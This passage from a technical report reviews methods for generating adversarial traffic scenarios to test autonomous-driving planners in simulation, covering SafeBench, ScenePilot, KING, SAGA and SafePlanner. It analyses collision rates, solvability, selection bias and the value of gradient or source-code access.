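Xu and colleagues don't publish collision rates for ordinary traffic, so the excess can't be calculated directly. They do publish an overall score between 0 and 1 in which the collision rate has a weight of 0.495. A driver that collides in a share c of scenes can't score much above 1 − 0.495c, so its score in ordinary traffic sets a rough upper limit on its base collision rate. The table gives this limit in brackets.

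| Input | SAC | TD3 | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four numbers (used for selection) | 83% (34) | 78% (35) | 60% (37) | 78% (81) |
| With directions | 68% (51) | 66% (31) | 74% (76) | – |
| With top-down image | 78% (33) | – | 42% (55) | – |
| With camera image | 83% (38) | – | 60% (79) | – |

For SAC with the four-number input, the excess is at least about 49 points. Four of the seven drivers not used in selection also have an excess of at least 17 points. For the other three, all PPO drivers, the ceiling on the base rate is above the collision rate, so the published figures are consistent with an excess of zero. Their true base rates may be far below the ceiling, because a driver can also score low by leaving the road or running red lights.

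### ScenePilot: crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided

SafeBench's selection rule counts collisions whether or not any driver could have avoided them. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a generator that works on SafeBench's situations and routes and looks for scenarios that are physically solvable but still make the ego vehicle fail. An avoidable collision points to a weakness in the driving software for developers to fix.

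ScenePilot trains a network to control the adversary, using two signals at every time step. The physical feasibility score σ starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas by the company Mobileye for the distance that vehicles should keep. Those formulas include a reaction delay and gentle braking. Ruan and colleagues remove the delay and assume maximum braking, which gives the shortest distance at which braking alone can still prevent a crash. For two vehicles approaching head-on at speeds v₁ and v₂, with maximum decelerations a₁ and a₂, it is

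d = v₁² / 2a₁ + v₂² / 2a₂.

The settings allow the ego vehicle 3 m/s² and the adversary 4 m/s². At 10 metres per second each, they need 16.7 + 12.5 = 29.2 metres. If they are only 20 metres apart, braking isn't enough, but they have about a second before contact, and the ego vehicle may be able to swerve. The program credits the sideways distance that the vehicles could gain in that time (½at²). It then computes the missing share of the required distance along the road, m₁, and across it, m₂, and combines them as

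σ = 1 − √(m₁² + m₂²).

Ruan and colleagues treat a negative σ as a state in which no braking or steering can prevent the collision.

The other signal, φ, estimates how likely this ego vehicle is to crash soon. A small network learns to estimate φ from six features of the interaction while the simulation runs. Its training target is 1 at a collision and shrinks by 5 percent for each tenth of a second before it, so a certain crash two seconds away has a risk of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Because collisions are rare, the training also uses a term based on the distance to the adversary, which gives the network a training signal between collisions.

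The adversary tries to maximise the risk signal φ while keeping the feasibility score σ above a threshold ε. When σ is below ε or about to fall below it, the training update aims only to restore feasibility. Otherwise it aims to raise the risk. Training sweeps ε from near 0 to 0.35. The collision rate fell as ε rose, from 37.6 percent for thresholds up to 0.1 to 10.7 percent between 0.2 and 0.3, and to zero at 0.35. In Red-light Running, the adversary caused collisions in 37 percent of runs with the risk signal alone, 75 percent with the feasibility score alone, and 93 percent with both.

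In the main experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained the adversary against a SAC driver and kept the ten most dangerous runs per route. They replayed these on SAC, PPO and TD3 drivers and report an average collision rate of 89.3 percent, 6.2 points above ChatScene, the strongest earlier generator they tested. ScenePilot leads ChatScene by 12.1 points on SAC and 7.4 on PPO but trails it by 0.6 on TD3. They acknowledge that choosing runs by a surrogate's failures may favour weaknesses specific to that surrogate, and the results are consistent with that.

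### One hundred left turns on seven driving stacks

SAC, PPO and TD3 are weak drivers with nearly identical inputs, so Ruan and colleagues added a test on more varied systems. They generated 100 unprotected-left-turn cases against Autopilot, CARLA's built-in driver, and replayed them on seven stacks. For comparison, they also generated cases against Autopilot with KING, which uses gradients to steer the adversary. AIM-BEV and TransFuser are the two neural-network planners from the KING experiments, and BehaviorAgent is a rule-based driver that comes with CARLA. The standard errors in the last column assume 100 independent cases for each method.

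| Stack | KING | ScenePilot | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (source) | 9% | 11% | +2 (4) |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% | +15 (4) |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% | +12 (4) |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% | 0 (6) |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% | +37 (6) |
| SAC | 60% | 79% | +19 (6) |
| PPO | 96% | 88% | −8 (4) |
| Average | 38% | 49% | +11 |

Ruan and colleagues report no base rates for these stacks, so none of the figures can be compared with ordinary driving. The differences between the two methods are easier to interpret. ScenePilot's cases are harder for AIM-BEV and TransFuser than the other method's, which supports the claim that the method works on more capable systems. TD3 alone accounts for almost half of the gain in the average.

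The experiment is weaker evidence that failures transfer than the average suggests, because Autopilot, the source planner, crashed in only 11 of the 100 cases made against it. At most 11 of BehaviorAgent's 77 crashes can therefore repeat an Autopilot failure, and at least 66 happened in cases that Autopilot drove through without crashing. The same is true of at least 68 of SAC's crashes and 77 of PPO's. Those crashes show that the traffic is difficult for these drivers, but they are not evidence that Autopilot's failures transfer.

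BehaviorAgent's identical collision rate on both sets suggests that it may often crash at this junction anyway. There is some evidence against this explanation for PPO, since a PPO driver in the main experiment collided in only 20 percent of the left-turn scenarios from Learning-to-collide. If it is the same driver, routine failure at left turns can't explain its rates of 88 and 96 percent here.

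### When no driver could have avoided the crash

Unsolvable scenarios can inflate a transfer rate because they crash every planner. Suppose 30 of 100 scenarios are unsolvable. Planner A crashes in those 30 and in 10 others. Planner B crashes in the same 30 and in 5 others where A doesn't crash. Of A's 40 crashes, 30 recur on B, which gives a transfer rate of 75 percent even though the two planners share no avoidable failures. Subtracting the base collision rate doesn't correct for this, because the unmodified scenarios didn't contain the impossible manoeuvres.

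How common such scenarios are depends on the generator. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took generated collisions, kept the adversary's path fixed, and replaced the ego vehicle's response with that of a careful reference driver based on a UN regulation. The reference driver avoided 7.3 percent of the collisions from the generator STRIVE, 44.8 percent of those from SafeSim, and 88.7 percent of those from their own method. But the reference driver can only brake, so steering might have prevented some of the remaining collisions. At roundabouts, where steering matters more, it avoided only 57.5 percent of the collisions from Xiao and colleagues' method.

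ScenePilot's feasibility score covers only the ego vehicle and the adversary, so a swerve counted as an escape might lead off the road or into a third car. *RiskStage* (2026) uses a stricter test, keeping a collision only if its program finds a response that stays on the road and avoids all other traffic. ScenePilot also assumes an instant reaction, but at 10 metres per second a car travels five metres during a half-second delay. Its braking limit of 3 m/s² is mild, though. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* allows up to 8 m/s² when it checks whether a crash was avoidable.

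Retraining a driver can also show whether a situation was solvable. SafeBench's Vehicle Passing scenarios crashed nearly every driver, so they may have been unsolvable. Ruan and colleagues trained their SAC driver further on generated scenarios from eight routes and tested it on the other two. Its collision rate in Vehicle Passing fell from 94 percent to zero, with the same four-number input. So the crashes came mostly from poor driving, although the retrained driver may simply have learned to wait behind the blockage.

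### When some planners' failures choose the test

A test built from scenarios that certain systems failed is harder for those systems than for others of equal quality. Suppose four drivers each crash in 30 percent of scenarios, independently of one another. SafeBench's rule would keep about 35 percent of the scenarios, and each of the four would crash in 57 percent of those. A fifth driver of equal quality that was not used in the selection would still crash in only 30 percent of them, so it would look almost twice as safe as the other four.

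Real drivers don't fail independently, so a new driver that resembles the original four will share some of their penalty, while one with a different design will share less and look better than it should. The gap in SafeBench is moderate. The four drivers used for selection average a 75 percent collision rate on the kept scenarios and the other seven average 67 percent, though the seven's richer inputs could explain some of the difference. The selection rule also discarded 788 scenarios that crashed one or none of the four, so the set contains no failures unique to one of them.

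Choosing scenarios by one planner's failures can affect a ranking, as a benchmark on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator, shows. The benchmark's Test14-hard set contains the 20 scenarios of each type on which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, did worst. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that PDM-Closed scored 90 out of 100 on randomly chosen scenarios and 65 on the hard ones, where the paper's own learned planner came first. The paper concludes that rule-based planners struggle to generalise to rare situations. But PDM-Closed was bound to do badly on scenarios chosen from its own worst results, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* criticises the set for this planner-specific bias. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) instead used difficult scenarios designed by hand. PDM-Closed's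 score fell to 42 percent, from 92 on common scenarios, but it was still the best planner tested. The two sets contain different situations, so this doesn't prove that selection alone made PDM-Closed lose its lead, but it makes the 2023 paper's conclusion about rule-based planners hard to defend.

SafeBench could have reduced the bias by selecting scenarios using planners that it did not rank, or by testing each of its four planners on scenarios selected using only the other three.

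### What a fixed set is good for

A shared set of scenarios is useful whether or not failures transfer between planners. Every system runs the same scenarios, so a tester can compare two planners scene by scene and repeat the test on next year's version. The tester needs only one run per scenario and a record of what happened, with no access to weights or source code and no search for new scenarios. A company could run all 2,352 SafeBench scenarios on its own machines and publish the results without showing anyone its planner.

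To interpret such results, the tester has to check that the scenarios are solvable and also run the unmodified versions. The Role-Typed study did both for its fixed sets of 100 scenarios. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenarios than on the originals, and none of their failures on the originals involved the vehicle that later became the attacker.

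A public set of scenarios also becomes less useful as a test as developers train on it. Further training on ScenePilot's scenarios cut the SAC driver's collision rate on the two held-out routes from 85.4 to 7.2 percent, averaged over all eight situations. The test scenarios came from several generators, so the driver hadn't just memorised ScenePilot's, but they covered the same eight situations as the training scenarios. The low rate may not hold in other situations.

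## KING: what gradients add to scenario search in the CARLA simulator

AdvSim, SafeBench and ScenePilot all searched for scenarios using only the behaviour of the driver under attack. To measure how much gradients help, Hanselmann and colleagues ran KING and five black-box searches against the same planner with the same computing budget. KING found the most collisions. However, its gradients come from the equations of vehicle motion, and adding gradients from the planner brought no further gain.

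### A replacement for CARLA's physics

CARLA's physics provides no derivatives, so KING replaces it with a differentiable bicycle model. The model's parameters come from earlier work that fitted them to CARLA's default car.

Each run lasts 20 seconds and has 80 time steps. The search can change the throttle and steering of every adversary at every step, which makes 160 numbers for one adversary and 640 for four. It starts from harmless traffic, in which a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulation steers the adversaries along routes near the ego vehicle's. Each iteration simulates the whole run in closed loop with the real planner, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the cost

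C = φ_ego + λ φ_adv + γ φ_road.

The first term is the distance between the ego vehicle and an adversary, averaged over the run. Only the adversary with the smallest average counts, so this term does not push the others towards the ego vehicle. The second term penalises adversaries that come within 1.25 metres of each other, and the third penalises those that approach the edge of the road. A search succeeds if the ego vehicle collides before any adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

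### Two routes for the gradient

Let κ be the bicycle model, which computes the next traffic state s from the current state and everyone's controls. R renders the observation o, and the planner π turns it into the ego vehicle's control a₀. If θ is an adversary's steering value at some earlier step, its effect on the traffic state passes from one step to the next as

ds(t+1)/dθ = [∂κ/∂s + ∂κ/∂a₀ · ∂π/∂o · ∂R/∂s] · ds(t)/dθ.

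The first term in the brackets is the direct route, and the second, which KING sets to zero, is the indirect route through the renderer and the planner.

Without that term, the gradient holds the ego vehicle's path fixed, so each update moves the adversary towards where the ego vehicle was in the last simulation. The ego vehicle does react when the planner runs again in the next iteration, but the gradient doesn't account for that reaction.

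Suppose the adversary is driving ahead of the ego vehicle, and braking a little harder would put it 2 metres further back at some moment. The direct gradient predicts that the gap will shrink by 2 metres. If the planner slows the ego vehicle enough to put it 1.5 metres further back, the gap shrinks by only 0.5 metres, so the gradient has the right sign but overstates the effect. A more cautious planner might drop back 2.5 metres, which would widen the gap and give the direct gradient the wrong sign. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect route matters more as planners become more robust.

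Hanselmann and colleagues tested AIM-BEV with the direct route alone, which is the standard method, and with both routes together. For TransFuser, they could use only the direct route because its sensor input is not differentiable.

Although the standard method is a gradient-based attack, it therefore doesn't need the planner's weights or source code. The tester must be able to run the planner step by step in a simulator and record where the ego vehicle goes. In this report's terms, KING has black-box access to the planner and white-box access to the vehicle dynamics. This allowed Ruan and colleagues to use KING against CARLA's rule-based Autopilot in their ScenePilot comparison.

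### KING against five black-box searches

The comparison used AIM-BEV on 80 routes through junctions in four CARLA towns, each with one, two and four adversaries. Every method had 180 seconds per route on one graphics card. Random search samples perturbations within fixed bounds, and SimBA is a variant that greedily improves the objective. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm, and Bandit-TD estimates gradients from differences between runs.

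| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall | GPU-seconds to reach 50% | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.7 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 14.3 | 1.73 |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 15.8 | 1.38 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 8.2 | 1.40 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | – | 4.43 |
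| KING, both routes | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 14.1 | 3.26 |
| KING, direct route only | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 7.8 | 1.90 |

The "20% higher success rate" in the abstract is a relative increase. KING found collisions in 198 of the 240 cases, 21 percent more than the 164 found by CMA-ES, the best black-box method. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points assuming independent cases, although the three traffic densities share the same routes.

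Hanselmann and colleagues don't give AIM-BEV's base collision rate on these routes. The methods can be compared without it, since they all start from the same traffic, but it would show how much any search adds. Random search produces collisions in two thirds of the cases, and KING's gradients raise that by about 16 percentage points.

Half of the cases are very easy. At the published speeds, random search needs about seven iterations to reach a 50 percent collision rate, CMA-ES about six and KING about four. KING and CMA-ES take almost the same GPU time to get there. With only one adversary, KING is slightly slower than random search to reach 50 percent.

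The gradient helps most in the harder half. CMA-ES found no collision in 76 cases, and KING found none in 42. KING therefore found a collision in at least 34 of the cases where CMA-ES did not. This matters to a tester who takes an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety.

The results only partly support the expectation that gradients help more as the number of adjustable values grows. KING's lead over the best black-box method in collision rate is 19 percentage points with one adversary, 8 with two and 10 with four. Its speed advantage does grow with more adversaries. With four, it reaches a 50 percent collision rate in 6.4 seconds, compared with 9.4 for CMA-ES and 15.2 for random search.

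### What the planner's own gradient added

The two KING rows in the table are the only direct test of how much AIM-BEV's weights help the search. Both versions use the same scenarios, objective and time limit, and differ only in whether they use the indirect route. Using it lowered the collision rate from 82.5 to 79.2 percent, a difference of about one standard error. With four adversaries, it raised the rate by one case out of 80.

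Computing time explains most of the lack of benefit. An iteration with both routes takes 3.26 seconds instead of 1.90, so 180 seconds allow about 55 iterations instead of 95. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) also compares the two versions at equal numbers of iterations and finds similar results, so the planner's gradient would have added little here even if computing it took no extra time.

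However, this is weak evidence about planner gradients in general. The gradients along the indirect route exploded, and Hanselmann and colleagues had to cap their size, which may have removed useful information along with the noise. Results also varied between attempts. An earlier version of the paper reported a preliminary run with both routes that reached 75.8 percent, and the later run improved on it by as much as the gap that remains. AIM-BEV is also easy to crash, and a planner that avoids most simple attacks would be a better test because its reactions would matter more.

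### A second planner, and a retrained one

Hanselmann and colleagues also ran KING against TransFuser, a planner that uses camera and lidar data, and report collisions in at least 80 percent of scenarios with four adversaries. The direct route therefore works on TransFuser, but they didn't run a black-box search on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradients have an advantage there.

For both planners, the rule-based driver could find no safe alternative in about 20 percent of all scenarios. With four adversaries, it could solve 76 percent of the collisions that KING found for AIM-BEV, so KING produced a solvable collision in about 60 percent of scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues don't publish the solvable share for the five black-box searches, so some of KING's lead could come from unsolvable scenarios, or the lead could be larger without them.

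A retraining experiment shows how closely KING's scenarios fit the planner they were made for. Hanselmann and colleagues saved about 300 solvable scenarios in which AIM-BEV crashed and set aside a fifth for testing. They then trained the planner further and replayed the same adversary paths.

| AIM-BEV version | Collisions on held-out KING scenarios | Collisions at ordinary busy junctions |
|---|---|---|
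| Original | 100% | 17.5% |
| Further training on ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Further training on ordinary traffic and KING scenarios | 28.6% | 8.1% |

Further training on ordinary traffic eliminated 43 percent of the crashes without making the planner safer at busy junctions. Only 57 percent of the failures therefore carried over to a new version of the same planner, even though its training included no adversarial scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that the paths are fixed, so a small change in speed or position can be enough to miss the adversary. The mixed training brought a real improvement, because it also cut collisions at the ordinary junctions by more than half.

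### SAGA and the claim of 45 percent

*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper by a different group from AdvSim's, makes a stronger case against black-box search. It reports that black-box methods needed more than 150 iterations on average against imitation-trained drivers and had a success rate of only 45 percent. The paper appeared in the March 2026 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*.

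SAGA's generator closely resembles KING. It uses a bicycle model, adjusts the same throttle and steering values, and keeps KING's three cost terms. It adds a fourth term for the difference in speed between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary. Unlike the standard version of KING, it also sends gradients back through the planner. Its two planners are AIM-BEV and TransFuser++, an improved TransFuser whose sensor input is not differentiable. For TransFuser++, Wang, Wu and colleagues replace the hard rendering steps with smooth approximations and estimate other gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring the effect.

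SAGA's reported collision rate is 86.25 percent with one adversary, compared with 67.50 percent for CMA-ES, and up to 80 percent with four. Its claimed overall success rate is 25 percent higher than that of black-box search and 2 percent higher than KING's. But 86.25 and 67.50 are exactly the rates that Hanselmann and colleagues published for KING and CMA-ES in 2022. So SAGA has no lead over KING's published result with one adversary, and it leads by one case in 80 with four.

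The 45 percent figure appears only in the introduction, which describes no experiment behind it, and it conflicts with the paper's own 67.50 percent for CMA-ES. The introduction cites SimBA, which reached 64 percent in the KING comparison. The iteration count doesn't match that comparison either, since SimBA had time for only about 130 iterations per route. Perhaps the 45 percent measures how consistently a method succeeds over repeated runs, as the wording partly suggests, but without a definition it can't be used as a measure of black-box search.

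The evidence that SAGA converges faster is also hard to interpret. SAGA's cost fell below 0.1 after about 350 iterations, while KING's was still around 0.15 after 500. But the two methods minimise different cost functions, so a lower value doesn't mean more or earlier collisions. Wang, Wu and colleagues also used an RTX 4090 graphics card, while the 2022 figures come from a much slower RTX 2080 Ti. If they copied the older baselines, as the identical rates suggest, the timings don't compare the methods on equal hardware.

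SAGA's diversity figures also seem inconsistent. The paper sorts collisions into ten types, and one type accounts for 52.11 percent of them. Entropy, which measures how evenly the collisions are spread across the types, can then be at most about 2.5 bits, but the paper reports 2.84. The two figures may come from different sets of scenarios. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, KING's comparison is the better evidence.

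### Separating access from everything else

KING's experiment controls for more factors than most do. All methods start from the same traffic, search over the same values and have the same time limit. Hanselmann and colleagues also tuned four of the black-box methods separately for each traffic density. Even so, two design choices may favour the gradient search.

KING's lead over black-box methods may depend partly on the search space. Raw throttle and steering values suit a gradient-based method, because gradients show how each value affects the final position. A black-box method has to find by trial and error which of hundreds of small changes keep a car on the road. AdvSim avoids this difficulty by checking candidate paths for plausibility before the search begins. Its Bayesian optimization clearly beat random search, whereas the two performed about equally in the KING comparison. The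 studies used different planners, simulators and objectives, but the contrast suggests that a better search space could reduce KING's lead.

The objective also affects the collision rate. With four adversaries, KING's rate was 60 percent with only the distance term and 79 percent with all three terms. Adding only the road-edge penalty to the distance term lowered the rate to 57.5 percent. Changing the cost terms can shift the rate by more than KING's overall lead over CMA-ES. Hanselmann and colleagues also set the weights λ and γ separately for each traffic density. If they tuned those weights on KING, other weights might have suited the black-box methods better.

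Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, come closer to isolating the gradient. They run the same sampling algorithm with and without it. To change a scenario x, the algorithm proposes

x′ = x + ε ∇log p(x) + noise,

where p is higher for scenarios that are both plausible and dangerous. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by a fixed probability rule. If the gradient is set to zero, the algorithm becomes an ordinary random walk. Both versions receive the same number of samples.

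Two of the test problems involve a camera-based driver, one overtaking on a highway and the other crossing a junction. The scenarios have 20 and 30 adjustable values, far fewer than KING's, and the gradient passes through both the renderer and the driver's network. Gradient methods clearly did better than black-box ones on the problems without cameras, which involve robot swarms and power grids, but on the camera problems an existing gradient method did no better than a black-box one. Dawson and colleagues suspect the renderer, because its gradients can vary wildly when one object hides another. The gradient version of their own method did better than the gradient-free version on some camera tasks. They attribute this to the method's rejection step, which can discard large steps caused by bad gradients.

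RADIUM doesn't settle what gradients contribute to finding failures, though. It alternates between finding failures and retraining the driver, and it measures how often the retrained driver fails. The gradient version uses gradients in both stages, so its advantage may come mostly from retraining, which adjusts about 64,000 network parameters, rather than from the search over 20 or 30 scenario values. Comparing the versions at equal sample counts also leaves out the extra time each gradient takes.

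### The case for black-box search

A black-box search can run on the simulator the developer already uses. Dawson and colleagues couldn't use CARLA and had to write their own simulator and renderer. KING keeps CARLA's graphics for TransFuser but not its vehicle physics, and its simplified simulation for AIM-BEV leaves out traffic lights and pedestrians, so no search in that simulation can find a failure at a red light. Gradients make the search more efficient but add another transfer problem, because a collision found in the simplified simulation has to recur under the full simulator's physics before it counts as a failure of the original system.

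Black-box methods also handle abrupt changes in outcome better. If an adversary reaches a junction slightly earlier, the planner may wait instead of go, and the collision disappears at once. The gradient on either side of that point doesn't reveal the jump. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, found that gradient sampling converged up to twice as fast on problems without cars, but they warn that it may do worse when outcomes have large discontinuities. Physical contact causes a similar problem. According to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), a robotics paper, simulator gradients lose their advantage as the contact model becomes more realistic, because they vary too much from one contact to the next. KING avoids this problem by ending the run at the first collision, but a test that had to follow a car after it hit a kerb couldn't stop there.

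Black-box methods also apply to more systems. Wang and colleagues designed AdvSim as a black-box attack so that it could test any lidar-based system. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. They also count a system as a black box if its internals are known but don't help with validation, as with very large neural networks.

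The main drawback of gradient-free search is that it needs many queries, which matters when each one takes a lot of compute. For a planner that needs realistic video, Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner in the loop would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. AIM-BEV takes under two seconds per run, so a black-box tester could search for longer. Hanselmann and colleagues extended the time limit for KING and Bandit-TD, and Bandit-TD partly caught up with the other black-box methods. They published no such extension for CMA-ES or random search, so it is unknown how much of KING's 14-point lead a longer search would remove.

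## SafePlanner: testing with the planner's source code

Unlike gradients, source code shows a tester the planner's decision rules, including the exact values at which a decision changes. Baidu publishes the code of its driving stack Apollo, but much of Apollo's planner consists of hand-written if-then rules, whose outputs jump and so provide no useful gradients. A neural planner with public weights has gradients but few rules to read. Software engineers call any test based on source code white-box testing, as *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) does, but this report

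classifies source code as gray-box access.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used access to the source code to test the planner in Apollo 7.0. They looked for collisions and for cars that stopped permanently or failed to complete their trip.

### From code to scenarios

Apollo's planner divides its work into scenes, stages and tasks. In each control cycle, it picks a scene, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Each scene runs a sequence of stages, which for the right turn are stopping at the line, creeping forward and driving through. Each stage runs tasks, which are small programs that choose and smooth the path and speed.

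From the code, Kim and colleagues extracted 14 scenes and 80 permitted transitions between them, counting those that stay in the same scene. They could test 30. Most of the others needed features missing from their simulator's maps, such as yield signs and parking spaces, or changes to Apollo's settings. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. Pick a transition, and choose a start and destination that take the ego vehicle through it.
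2. Add one other vehicle in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It speeds up, slows down or holds its speed while it cuts in, cuts out or keeps its lane. Dropping the combinations that pose no threat leaves 32 behaviours.
3. Run the whole driving stack in the simulator and score the result.
4. Keep the highest-scoring scenarios, randomly change the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, and repeat.

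The score is a weighted sum of three averages: the distance between the two vehicles, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre, and its angle to the lane. None of these comes from the source code, so a black-box tester with a map could run the same search in steps 3 and 4. The code supplies the starting scenarios and later helps explain the failures.

### Fifteen causes, and what the code contributed

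SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests from 712 seed scenarios and found 520 hazardous behaviours, equal to 2.5 percent of the tests. At most 113 were collisions. In the other 407 or more, the car got stuck or failed its mission, which the collision rates in the AdvSim and KING experiments would not have counted. Kim and colleagues don't report how often Apollo fails on the same routes without the other vehicle, so it is unknown how much that vehicle raised the failure rate.

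SafePlanner sorted the 520 failures into 156 groups and traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. It also ran the full method for nine hours against three reduced versions to see which parts mattered. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

| Version | Scenarios built from the code | Search guided by the score | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePlanner | yes | yes | 10 |
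| Without the guided search | yes | no | 7 |
| Without the code-based scenarios | no | yes | 7 |
| Random | no | no | 4 |

The version without code-based scenarios is the closest to an ordinary black-box search, and it found seven faults, compared with SafePlanner's ten. The three-fault lead is small, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also didn't test an established black-box method such as Bayesian optimization. Part of the lead may come from having a systematic list of situations rather than from using the code, since a tester could list stop signs, traffic lights and emergency stops without reading any code.

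Source code also lets a tester measure coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. SafePlanner's tests ran 83.63 percent of the functions and took 63.22 percent of the possible branches. These figures cover only the behaviour-planning code, and exclude unreachable code and code for scenes outside the test. The tests never ran the creep stage of the right turn, because the planner skips it above a certain speed and the car's settings always put it above that speed. A black-box tester would see that the car never creeps, but not that its developers had meant it to.

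But code that runs safely in one test can fail in another. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it was already slowing down from 30. For Autoware, another open-source stack, the difference was 22 metres. A test of braking from 30 metres per second therefore doesn't establish that the car can brake safely when it starts from 27.5.

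### Tracing a failure to its cause

During each test, SafePlanner records Apollo's internal messages, such as the current scene, the reason for a stop, and whether the car has planned a new route. Kim and colleagues used these records to group failures by hand, then read the code to find what caused each one.

In 48 of the failures, the car gets stuck at a stop sign for the same reason. It tries to change lanes before a right turn, fails, and plans a new route, which erases the planner's history. If the car's front end has already crossed the stop line, the planner then classifies the scene as lane following. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and the planner can remove this wall only in the stop-sign scene, so the car waits forever. From outside the planner, this failure would look like any other case of a car stopping too long.

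Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes. The failures disappeared with no apparent side effects, which is good evidence for those four diagnoses. The other 11 diagnoses are based on manual analysis.

In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) automated such diagnosis for Apollo 9.0 with language-model agents and tested them on nine real bugs from Apollo's history. The agents identified the faulty module in eight cases using only recordings of the modules' messages and the traffic scene. When also given the source code and documentation, they placed the faulty class, a unit of code within the module, among their top five suspects in seven cases. Nine bugs is a small sample, but the result suggests that internal signals can often narrow a fault to one module without source code.

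### Reading a threshold

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) used the code to guide the search itself. Their tool, PlanFuzz, looks for situations in which a planner needlessly stops or abandons a manoeuvre. It adds only objects that shouldn't affect the planner's driving, such as boxes beside the road, and reports a fault if the planner reacts to them.

One fault in Apollo 5.0 depends on a simple threshold. The planner keeps 0.4 metres away from static obstacles and treats a lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres. Suppose a 2.7-metre lane has a box on each side, at distances g₁ and g₂ outside the lane edges, both under 0.4 metres. The remaining width is

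w = 2.7 − (0.4 − g₁) − (0.4 − g₂) = 1.9 + g₁ + g₂.

The car stops if g₁ + g₂ is less than 0.21 metres, even though the lane is empty. A tester who has read the code can place both boxes 10 centimetres outside the lane, which leaves 2.10 metres between them and stops the car permanently. At 11 centimetres, the space is 2.12 metres and the car drives on. Two runs, one on each side of the threshold, confirm the rule.

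A black-box tester sees only whether the car stops. If the tester draws each box's distance at random between 0 and 2 metres, about one try in 180 produces a stop, and a near miss gives the same result as an empty road. After the first stop, the tester can find the threshold easily by moving both boxes together and halving the interval each time, which narrows a range of one metre to one centimetre in seven runs. In this example, the code mainly saves the tester from guessing which objects and distances matter.

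Halving also assumes that a planner that passes a hard case will pass every easier one. Li and colleagues found exceptions in all four end-to-end models they tested and in one of four modular stacks. In the situations where exceptions occurred, they affected 1.7 to 7.3 percent of tests.

PlanFuzz finds such thresholds automatically. It adds instructions to the planner's code that record how far each relevant comparison is from flipping. With both boxes 30 centimetres outside the lane, the remaining width is 39 centimetres above the threshold, and at 20 centimetres it is 19 above. The planner drives on in both cases, but the smaller gap shows that the search is closer to making it stop. PlanFuzz combines these gaps into one score, weighting each by the number of logical steps between its comparison and the decision to stop.

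PlanFuzz took 165 seconds on average to find the box fault, and random sampling took 1,278. Across all nine faults that Wan and colleagues found, PlanFuzz averaged 46 seconds and random sampling 208, with ten runs per method. These times are short because PlanFuzz feeds recorded scenes straight to the planning code, without a closed-loop simulation. Random sampling found all nine faults within the 24-hour limit, so the guidance only made the search faster. The comparison may favour PlanFuzz, because it used starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. A general-purpose testing tool, with neither the guidance nor the rules for placing objects, found none of the nine faults in 24 hours.

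### Would another planner fail in the same way?

SafePlanner tested one version of one planner, so it offers no direct evidence on transfer. The stop-sign fault probably doesn't carry over to planners with a different structure, because it requires a planner that can switch to the wrong scene and a wall that only one scene can remove. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) describes one such planner, Autoware, which handles lane keeping, lane changes and intersections within a single lane-driving scenario. Autoware may have deadlocks of its own, but there is no obvious reason why a scenario built around Apollo's scene switch would trigger them.

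Wan and colleagues found the box fault in both Apollo 3.0 and 5.0, whose planners differ considerably, and confirmed that it was still present in 6.0. A separate search found the same flaw in Autoware, whose code is quite different and whose buffer is 1.2 metres. Both planners rest on the assumption that a fixed distance from obstacles is always reasonable, however narrow the road. *ROCAS* (2024) also traces a collision in Apollo 7.0 to Apollo's buffer setting.

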